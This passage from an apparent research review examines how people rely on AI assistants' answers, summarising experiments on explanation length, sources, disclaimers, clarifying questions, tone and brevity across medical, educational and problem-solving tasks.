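The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Users also passed over correct suggestions, which is under-reliance in the strict sense. But the models were inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

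Lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because doctors have had a similar problem. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, about half of them still in training. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it. Newer models may well be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but higher exam scores wouldn't show this, because Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with them.

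Learners can also ignore good advice. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students working on quiz problems with ChatGPT, students ignored a correct suggestion and then answered wrongly in 14.6% of attempts, but followed an incorrect suggestion in only about 4%. The study concludes that they did not over-rely on ChatGPT, but these figures alone can't support that, because both are shares of all attempts. If ChatGPT was usually right, the students had few chances to follow it into an error. In another 21% of attempts, they tried to apply ChatGPT's help and still failed, which is a problem of understanding rather than trust.

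Overconfidence may explain why some novices reject help that others accept too easily. The trivia players were not novices, but their teams were far more likely to reject an AI's correct answer when they felt sure of their own wrong one. Novices may be more likely to over-rely on AI if they know they are novices and to under-rely if they don't, so "less experienced users" could include two groups that need opposite corrections.

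### AI literacy and self-assessment

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that teaching people how AI systems work and where their limits are can help them decide when to rely on AI. The result that seems to contradict this most directly comes from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). Participants solved 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with GPT-4o, a model well behind current ones, and then estimated how many they had got right. A second study added a group without AI and offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

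| | Average score (of 20) | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-4o, first study | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| With GPT-4o, second study | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI, second study | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People who used AI overestimated themselves by about as much as people who didn't. In the second study, people were also about equally bad at knowing which of their answers were right with and without the AI, scoring 0.62 with it and 0.61 without it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Weak performers normally overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect. Fernandes and colleagues report that this effect disappeared among AI users, but they base this on a statistical model of skill and bias. In the raw scores of the first study, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7.

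One plausible reason for the flatter pattern is that many people submitted much the same answers. In the first study, 59% described relying heavily on the AI, often by copying in the question and taking the reply. A good score is then weak evidence of a person's own reasoning, and people lose one of the usual signs that a task is beyond their ability.

People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more, but the effect was small. The correlation was 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The other parts of the AI literacy questionnaire, critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had weaker correlations with overestimation, only one of which was statistically significant. Self-rated technical understanding had no clear relation to people's actual scores.

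This does not show that training fails, because nobody in these studies received any. The literacy scores were also self-ratings, and people who overestimate their logic may also overestimate their knowledge of AI, which would produce the correlation even if literacy did no harm. In addition, the studies measured how well people judged their own scores, and someone can misjudge a score without accepting more wrong answers. The results do undermine the assumption that people who understand the technology will automatically monitor their own use of it well. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from HIIT, the Finnish institute behind the research, co-author Robin Welsch suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work with these systems.

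Trials that teach people about AI are a better test, and so far their results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI-literacy lesson improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 study that it cites found that a short lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations. These results are compatible, because a student can learn to ask better questions and still be unable to recognize a wrong answer. The trivia players had no lesson, but improved by seeing which AI teammates turned out to be right, information that an ordinary chatbot seldom gives its users.

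## Experiments on length, explanations, sources and warnings

A company can change the form of its assistant's answers more easily than it can change what its users know. Researchers have tested many such changes, mostly on members of the public who knew little about the questions. Some made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Others reduced over-reliance only by making people accept fewer answers, both right and wrong.

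### Length and stated certainty

Steyvers and colleagues wrote nine styles of explanation that varied in length and stated certainty, which allows an unusually direct test of length. They showed 179 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and an explanation in one of the styles, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The questions came from exams or trivia collections, and the models got between 37% and 50% of them wrong.

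Stated certainty had a strong effect, with the lowest ratings going to answers that began with "I am not sure". Length also mattered. People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in those with short ones than in answers that gave no reasons at all. The Bayes factors for these two comparisons were 25 and over 100. (A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if length makes a difference as if it makes none.)

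The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination scores averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none (guessing would score 0.5), and the data favored no difference by about four to one. We would expect this result if readers take length as a sign of competence. It is weaker evidence against the idea that detail helps people check an answer, because these readers had little knowledge to check it with.

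The scores are probably low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to how sure the model was, so a reader who took "I am sure" seriously was following a random signal. Another 122 people, who rated the models' ordinary explanations, had slightly better discrimination, at 0.59 to 0.60. But the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, and their explanations conveyed little of it.

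Steyvers and colleagues used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording matched those probabilities. They kept only the ratings where chance had paired an unsure explanation with a low probability, a confident one with a high probability, and so on. In this subset, both calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own answers to the exam questions did not. Across the exam experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39%. Accurate statements of uncertainty can help novices recognize which answers to doubt, but novices then need another source to find the right answer.

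People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at this than others. With GPT-3.5, their discrimination was 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest. Because these were self-ratings, real experts might still have done better.

Assistants may write at length because people like it. Developers train models partly on people's choices between answers, and Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models pick up a preference for detail from those choices. If so, people's preference for long answers also makes them too confident in those answers.

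### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people answer factual and math questions with ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4o). People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. The researchers then had them try again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or to say why it might be wrong. People gave the same final answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

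Looking at sources was more useful. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and a participant who had accepted its answer noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues invented an assistant called Theta and prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine based on language models. Each of 308 people answered eight questions with Theta's help, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's results, the final one on the assumption that people would behave the same way if Theta were right nine times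 in ten.

| Form of answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions, Theta right 50% of the time | Correct decisions, Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

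Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. In the statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. Sources raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about a third and cut the odds of agreeing with a wrong one by about 40%. The increase for right answers is not statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers is (p = .002), so sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

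In the first row, people given a bare answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They took 32 from children's books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people, and kept 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so the wrong answers must have seemed more plausible than the right ones. Participants also didn't record their own answer first, so "agreed" includes people who already believed what Theta told them. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to ordinary use, and the differences between the rows are more informative.

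These results don't support removing explanations. Sources alone gave the best results in this experiment, where half of Theta's answers were wrong. If Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, an explanation with sources would do best, and above about 75%, even an explanation alone would do better than sources alone. Adding sources to an explanation would help at any level of accuracy, because it slightly raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones.

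Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them and 19.5% for those who had none. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Those who opened a source still answered incorrectly in 63% of these cases, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Users would presumably do worse with an assistant that cites pages that don't exist or don't support its claims.

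Explanations and sources also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came with neither, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 26% when it came with both.

Some wrong answers had explanations that contradicted themselves. One response answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share less than half. Another claimed that skin contains more water than lungs do, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 69.7% of these wrong answers, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Si and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in a smaller study of fact-checking.

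Even a novice can check an answer for contradictions, because this requires no knowledge beyond what is on the screen. But the evidence for this effect comes from only three questions, because Kim and colleagues used contradictions that the models happened to produce and did not insert any. People may have found those three wrong answers less believable for other reasons. About 70% still accepted the contradictory answers, so most readers either missed the contradiction or didn't care. Better models may contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, which would make this clue less useful. An assistant could instead give readers reasons for doubt by arguing against its answer as well as for it.

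### Disclaimers, highlighted words and withheld answers

Almost every assistant displays a warning that it can make mistakes. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate remedies among 400 participants, who received advice from GPT-4o. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and guessed the number of beans in two jars. Each time, they answered, saw the advice, and answered again. Good and bad advice were equally common.

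One group saw the plain advice. A second group saw the same advice followed by an instruction to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. A third group saw the advice with highlights on words the model had given a low probability when generating them. A fourth group got an argument or a calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

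| Advice | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer, the highlighting and withholding the answer all reduced over-reliance in Bo and colleagues' experiment. To measure how well people told right advice from wrong, they divided the rate of accepting right advice by the rate of accepting wrong advice. Only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04). Withholding the answer and highlighting mostly made people accept less advice, though the drop in accepting right advice was not statistically significant.

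In the bean-jar task, none of the remedies helped people tell good advice from bad. Withholding the answer had the largest effect, cutting reliance on good advice from 91% to 67% and on bad advice from 85% to 57%, if any movement toward the advice counts as reliance. Many people seem to have decided that finishing the calculation wasn't worth the trouble, which fits the explanation that reliance depends on how much effort checking takes.

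There are reasons to be cautious about the disclaimer's success. Bo and colleagues made twelve comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, so one result at p = .04 would not be surprising even if nothing worked. The disclaimer also told participants to verify the advice, but the experiment asked them not to consult anything else, so it can only have worked by making them think harder. Participants saw it four times, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day may see such a sentence thousands of times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore it.

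A more basic problem with highlighting is that a model can give a word a low probability either because a fact is doubtful or because several other words would have done equally well. The second is no reason for doubt, but readers can't tell which applies. Highlighting was also the only remedy that lowered people's ratings on all three of the study's questions, which asked whether the advice seemed accurate, was helpful and made them more confident.

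None of this made people good at judging their own decisions. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they decided correctly. But among people who followed the advice, those who saw the disclaimer were the only group whose confidence rose significantly less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

Withholding an answer is a form of "cognitive forcing", which makes people stop and think. Designers can add a delay, make people answer first, or remove the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that cognitive forcing could reduce over-reliance on AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* interprets this work as suggesting that interruptions can help even people who don't enjoy analytical thinking.

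The experiment by Bo and colleagues is less encouraging. Everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, yet the group given plain advice still accepted 56% of the wrong advice on the logic questions. People spent the most time on advice when the answer was withheld, nearly twice as long relative to their first attempt on the bean jars, but the disclaimer had the clearest benefit and added little time. A pause gives people time to use what they know, but if they don't know enough to find the error, a longer pause may only make them doubt right answers too.

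### Warnings about health advice

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* tested warnings in health, where a novice's mistakes can be serious. All 500 participants read the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness, with unedited answers from GPT-5.2. One group saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The others first worked through cards that each described a risk, showed a bad answer to a health question and explained what was wrong with it.

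The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale (d = -0.45). Cards about risks specific to health lowered it more than cards about the risks of AI in general. Explaining how language models produce text made no reliable difference. The cards also didn't make people more confident in deciding when to use AI. That confidence was already high, at 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards.

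People who knew least about AI, as measured by a two-question quiz, reacted most strongly to the warning cards. In the group without cards, low scorers trusted AI the most and were the most confident that they knew when to rely on it. The cards lowered their trust, bringing it closer to that of high scorers, but only high scorers became more confident in deciding when to use AI.

Participants' written comments afterward suggest the same thing. Many concluded that they should check important information, but few described what they would check or how. One wrote that some of the example answers had seemed fine until the card explained what was wrong with them, and novices have the same difficulty spotting errors in real answers.

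Participants did not have to accept or reject particular answers, so we know that the warnings lowered trust, but not whether they helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect also depended on what people wanted from AI. After reading the cards, people were less inclined to prefer AI over ordinary web search for medical questions, but they still preferred it for emotional companionship.

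### Clarifying questions and a conversational tone

A friendly or attentive assistant can produce the opposite problem. Assistants now often ask a question or two about what the user wants before answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how these questions affect what people do with the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday tasks each, such as buying a smart lock or planning a dinner, with a list of firm requirements. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one.

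The questions raised the share of answers people accepted without changes from 61% to 76% for good answers and from 39% to 52% for flawed ones. The gap between the two only grew from 22 points to 24, so people distinguished good answers from flawed ones about as well as before. They also spent less time reading, 55 seconds on average instead of 81, and were more satisfied. Their stated trust in the assistant did not change, so a survey of trust would not have shown any of these effects.

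Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because an answer that follows your stated preferences suits you better. But people also seem to have assumed that if the assistant had asked about a topic, it would get that topic right. In the smart-lock task, for example, the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install the lock themselves. If they did, it recommended a lock they could install, but it would take two weeks to arrive and they needed it within one. People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a mistake elsewhere.

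At the end, Zheng and colleagues revealed the mistakes and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People who remembered noticing a mistake had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing and 90% for those who had only suspected a problem. These answers relied on memory, and people may have wanted to look observant. Still, the pattern suggests that vague suspicion, which is what a general warning produces, does little to reduce acceptance unless people can find the specific error.

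The mistakes in this study were also easier to catch than most. The requirements stayed on the screen, and participants had to wait at least 20 seconds after the answer appeared before they could continue. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement, but only one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources provided. The researchers therefore left factual errors out of the main experiment, although these are the errors novices are least equipped to find.

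A conversational tone can also increase belief. In an experiment with 477 people, Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had a health assistant give false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the more conversational version more credible. The researchers think the tone makes people forget their usual reservations about machines, such as their lack of intuition.

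Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could verify the answer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the claim, some had to click it to continue, and some had none of these. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of those given the choice clicked the button. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked.

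Where clicking was optional, people who clicked may already have been more doubtful. A bigger limitation is that every answer was false, so anything that lowered belief looked like an improvement. Kim and colleagues included right answers as well as wrong ones, so their experiment gives better evidence that people benefit from something they can check.

### Whether brevity makes models less accurate

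In most of these experiments, researchers kept the answer fixed and changed how it looked, but an assistant told to be brief may give a different answer. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Phare* on 17 models, all now well behind the best. They asked questions based on satire and other false material, with standing instructions that were either neutral or asked for a short reply. A model passed if a majority of three other language models judged that it did not go along with the falsehood. When asked to be brief, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%.

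One of the questions was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won the elections. No country planned this, but one sample answer describes an Italian plan with a secret agreement and a code name. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, a post from the company behind the test, suggests that rejecting a false premise takes space, so a model told to be brief must either invent something or seem unhelpful.

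That may be part of the reason, but "no such plan exists" is only four words, and the invented Italian plan is long. An instruction such as "answer in a few words" may lead a model to treat the question as one that has an answer.

Le Jeune and colleagues also found that 10 of the 17 models were up to 15% worse at correcting false claims when the user sounded sure of them. A novice who is sure of a misconception is therefore less likely to be corrected. The researchers measured the effects of tone and brevity on different sets of questions, so we can't assume that the two effects add up.

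Other tests have found that brevity improves accuracy. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) looked at problems on which large models did worse than small ones. Asking for brief answers raised the large models' accuracy on these problems by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. The large models' typical answer fell from 197 tokens (words or parts of words) to 78, while the small models' answers shrank by only 15%. The benefit was not universal, and much of it may come from how the researchers selected the problems. A model will probably do better on a second attempt at questions where it did unusually badly, whatever we change.

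Longer answers also have more room for unsupported claims. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) had a system answer 50 questions from supplied texts, once in a short sentence, once without guidance on length and once in detail. GPT-5.1 scored how faithful each answer was to the text. On one of the three question sets, longer answers were clearly less faithful (a correlation of -0.56). On the other two, the link was weaker and could have been chance. An unfaithful answer is harder for a reader to check against the source, though it may still be true, since a model may add a correct fact from elsewhere.

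The way a developer shortens answers also affects their quality. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method that stops a model early, but only once its answer is complete, with cutting the text off at the same length. Full answers scored 8.42 out of 10 for quality, those stopped once complete scored 8.04, and those cut off scored 6.46. The difference between the two methods was much larger than the difference between full answers and those stopped once complete.

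Training a model too hard to be concise can also make it less accurate. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained small medical models with different amounts of pressure to be brief and tested them on 1,000 exam questions. Mild pressure made responses 72.8% shorter, and accuracy rose from 40.8% to 44.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the pressure cut accuracy to 31.9%, and doubling it again cut it to 4.6%. Average length hardly changed as accuracy fell, so a developer who measured only length would have missed the drop.

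Assistants often write more than they need to. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) gave models prompts for which a short answer was enough, and many still added context, qualifications or restatements. More capable models were not consistently more concise, and unneeded length had risen slightly over time. Cutting this padding should have little effect on accuracy.

These findings are compatible if brevity removes some errors and adds others. A short answer contains fewer claims that could be false, but a model told to be brief may be less likely to point out that a question rests on a mistake. Novices probably ask more such questions, so they are more at risk from a blanket instruction to be brief. A developer could tell the model to answer briefly unless the user is mistaken, but this would work only when the model notices the mistake.

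## Experiments on short and full answers for users who know more or less

Few researchers have given both short and full answers to people who know different amounts, which is the comparison needed to tell whether terse answers harm novices in particular. In most of these experiments, people who knew little did worse with a bare or technical answer than with an explained one. Only one experiment deliberately included wrong answers, and it was too small to settle whether terse answers lead novices into error. Explanations also harmed knowledgeable people less than expected from the expertise reversal effect.

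### Judging answers to hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high school graduates online. Each participant saw eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a model much weaker than those of late 2026, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right. They earned $3 for taking part, plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

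The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only R1's answer. The other groups each saw the answer with one addition: an argument that it was right, arguments for and against it, R1's full reasoning, or a summary of that reasoning. A different model wrote the arguments afterward, so they may not match how R1 reached its answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False-trust share | Correct judgments |
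|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' tables, every kind of explanation lowered the false-trust share and raised the share of correct judgments compared with the bare answer. Two-sided explanations had the lowest false-trust share, and people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones and that the other kinds persuade without informing. The tables also conflict with their statement that no other explanation brought false trust below the level for the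 bare answer "while maintaining accuracy".

They also write that only two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but summaries of the reasoning did too. With a summary, people accepted 5.6 points more of the right answers and 3.2 points fewer of the wrong ones than with a bare answer. Every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers was 6.2 points with a bare answer, 15 with a summary, 16 with an argument for the answer, 20.8 with a two-sided explanation and 21 with the full reasoning.

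All of these differences involve few judgments. The percentages for the bare answer and the two-sided explanation are consistent with 192 judgments per group. If so, each group accepted 110 answers, of which 52 were wrong with the bare answer and 45 with the two-sided explanation. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests, and a difference of seven could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also changed length and content together, since the two-sided explanations could run to 500 words and the one-sided arguments to 250. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, studied length with 24 professionals who judged GPT-5's reasoning. They estimated that people spotted a wrong conclusion 54% of the time when the text was of medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. But they used only seven wrong texts, so some of the errors may have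 been easier to see regardless of length, and they did not separate people by knowledge.

### People who knew the answer and people who didn't

Before seeing R1's answer to a problem, participants in Palod and colleagues' study said whether they knew the answer immediately, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve it. The table shows the share of correct judgments, with the false-trust share in parentheses.

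| What people saw | Knew the answer | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Argument for the answer | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |

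This is the most direct evidence that terse answers serve novices badly. When people couldn't solve a problem and saw only the answer, their judgments were slightly worse than chance, and every kind of explanation improved them. When they knew the answer, they did best with no explanation. The difference between these two effects was largest for the full reasoning and the two-sided explanation, and almost the same for both. Compared with the answer alone, the full reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points when people couldn't solve the problem and lowered it by 16.4 points when they knew the answer. The two-sided explanation raised it by 10 points and lowered it by 18.5 points, respectively.

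Some of these percentages are based on only a few judgments. The 61.5% appears to be 8 correct out of 13, so one more correct judgment would have raised it to 69%. The 80.0% appears to be 28 out of 35. Among people who couldn't solve the problem, the figures fit 28 out of 60 for the bare answer and 51 out of 90 for the two-sided explanation. The reversal with the two-sided explanation isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold, even if the judgments are treated as independent, which they weren't, because each person made eight.

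The columns also differ in procedure. People rated their own familiarity, and those who claimed to know an answer had to give it before they saw R1's, so they could compare the two. Nobody else had to answer first, which may explain some of the advantage in the first column. The groups may also have differed from the start. People in the bare-answer group seem to have claimed immediate knowledge of 35 problems, compared with only 13 in the two-sided group. If the bare-answer group really knew more, the comparison between whole groups makes the bare answer look more effective than it is.

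Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided explanations for people who are unsure of the solution. These explanations worked best for people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. But among people who couldn't solve it, those who saw the full reasoning made more correct judgments and had a lower false-trust share.

One sample explanation suggests why arguments against an answer may be of limited use to a novice. The problem is a definite integral, and R1's answer is correct. The argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. Someone who knows calculus can check the step and dismiss the objection, but a novice has a new reason to doubt a correct answer and no way to resolve the doubt. The researchers had instructed the model to object to every answer, right or wrong, so it had to produce objections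 even to this one.

People were also poor judges of which explanations were helping them. They said 83.0% of the time that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning, although only the full reasoning came from the process that produced the answer. People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful, but they judged more answers correctly when they found it unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Reasoning that a reader can't follow may be a mild sign that the answer is wrong, perhaps because R1's text was more confused on problems it got wrong.

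### The same behavior with a more accurate assistant

Most people would stop using an assistant that was wrong half the time. If an assistant were right 95% of the time, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the rates Palod and colleagues measured, the false-trust share would be about 4.5% for the bare answer and 3.5% for the two-sided explanation. That is a gap of one point, compared with more than six points when half the answers are wrong.

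Rejecting right answers becomes a larger problem than accepting wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, people who see only the answer would accept 2.7 wrong ones and reject 37.6 right ones, while people who see a two-sided explanation would accept 2.3 and reject 30.7. The ranking of the explanations changes too. People would decide correctly 73.6% of the time with full reasoning, 72.4% with a one-sided argument, 67.0% with the two-sided explanation and 65.2% with the summary. The answer alone would still come last, at 59.7%.

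In this scenario, if a two-sided explanation replaced a one-sided argument, people would accept about 0.5 fewer wrong answers and reject six more right ones per 100 answers. That trade is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer is at least about 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one. These figures are not forecasts, because people would presumably accept more answers from an assistant they had seen do well. They do show that the assistant's error rate heavily affects the case for two-sided explanations but not the case against bare answers.

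### Repairing code with short and long error messages

In programming, researchers can measure whether an explanation helps people complete a task by checking whether their program passes its tests. In *Beyond the Traceback*, Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026) gave 103 people a short, faulty Python program and an error message, and allowed them three attempts to fix the program. One of the four programs called a function named "maximum", which Python doesn't have.

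Some participants saw Python's standard error message. Others saw a concise rewrite of about 20 to 25 words, which named the error and its line and hinted at a fix. The rest saw a scaffolded rewrite of three to five supportive sentences, which also suggested what the programmer had been trying to do. Neither rewrite included the corrected code. The researchers divided participants into novices and experts with an eight-question test, and used years of Python experience to classify those with middling scores. This is better than self-rating alone, though even the novices had all used Python before.

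| | Standard message | Concise rewrite | Scaffolded rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who repaired the program | 6 of 13 (46%) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Experts who repaired the program | 15 of 22 (68%) | 18 of 22 (82%) | 19 of 21 (90%) |

Moraru and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in repairs, number of attempts or time taken. Among novices, the three kinds of message differed by one or two successful repairs, so the study provides almost no evidence about which suits them best. Contrary to expectations, experts made the most repairs with the longest message, and this pattern was stronger than the one among novices.

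One program accounts for much of that pattern. Its standard error message pointed to the wrong line, while both rewrites pointed to the right one. Two of six experts fixed this program with the standard message, five of six with the concise rewrite and four of five with the scaffolded one. On the other three programs, experts succeeded in 13 of 16 attempts with the standard message, 13 of 16 with the concise rewrite and 15 of 16 with the scaffolded one. The concise rewrite therefore helped experts only where it corrected a misleading message, and its style seems to have made no difference.

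The messages affected participants' opinions more clearly than their repairs. Participants overall rated the concise rewrites as less mentally demanding than the standard messages, with simpler vocabulary and sentences. Novices reported less wasted effort with the concise version (p = .039). Experts rated the scaffolded version as wordier than the standard one (p = .035), even though 90% of those who saw it succeeded. A company choosing between these messages by asking users would have picked the concise one for everybody.

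The rewrites came from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and Moraru and colleagues did not test a stronger one. They also included no deliberately wrong messages, so their results concern whether people can use help, not whether they over-rely on it. They suggest that the longer text may have given novices more to read while they were still struggling to understand the program. Another possibility is that a hint is useful only to someone who knows how to act on it. Telling a novice that a function doesn't exist may not help if they don't know which function to use instead.

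### Plain versions of technical texts

In larger experiments on rewriting, people read either a technical text or a plainer version of it. These texts also contain no deliberate errors, but the experiments show how length and simplicity affect readers with different backgrounds.

*Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with about 200 people each. Participants read summaries of scientific papers at three levels of difficulty and rated their own familiarity with each topic. The most technical version consisted of sentences from the paper and averaged 483 words. A science writer wrote the plainest version in the first experiment and GPT-3 wrote it in the second, and both could leave things out. In the third, the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain every detail and remove none. The last column below shows how much easier the least familiar readers found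 the plainest version than the most technical one, on a five-point scale.

| Author of the plainest version | Average length | Information kept | Gain in ease of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science writer | 359 words | 48% | 1.49 points |
| GPT-3 | 259 words | 42% | 1.64 points |
| GPT-3.5, told to keep everything | 1,005 words | 98% | 0.36 points |

The least familiar readers found plain language easier whether short or long, but most of the benefit disappeared when the summary explained everything and was twice as long as the original. The easiest answer for a complete beginner may therefore be short and simple, but not so terse that it explains nothing. The comparison across rows is rough because each experiment had different participants.

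People can also find a text easy to read without understanding it. August and colleagues asked people how confident they were that they had understood, but did not test them. The least familiar readers were more confident after reading the plain summaries, including those that left out more than half of the information. Some of that confidence may have come from not knowing what was missing.

Readers who knew more about a topic rated all three versions about equally. But in the first two experiments, those who rated themselves most familiar with a topic opened fewer sections of the plain summaries than of the technical ones. The difference was 0.68 sections out of five in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. Across all three experiments, people most often skipped the section on the limitations of the research.

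Some of these readers may have overstated their knowledge. In the second experiment, people chose the top rating, "I have written research papers on this topic", for 54 of 573 summaries. Nobody chose it in the first experiment, and people chose it five times in the third. The second experiment also used online workers who were less strictly vetted than those in the other two.

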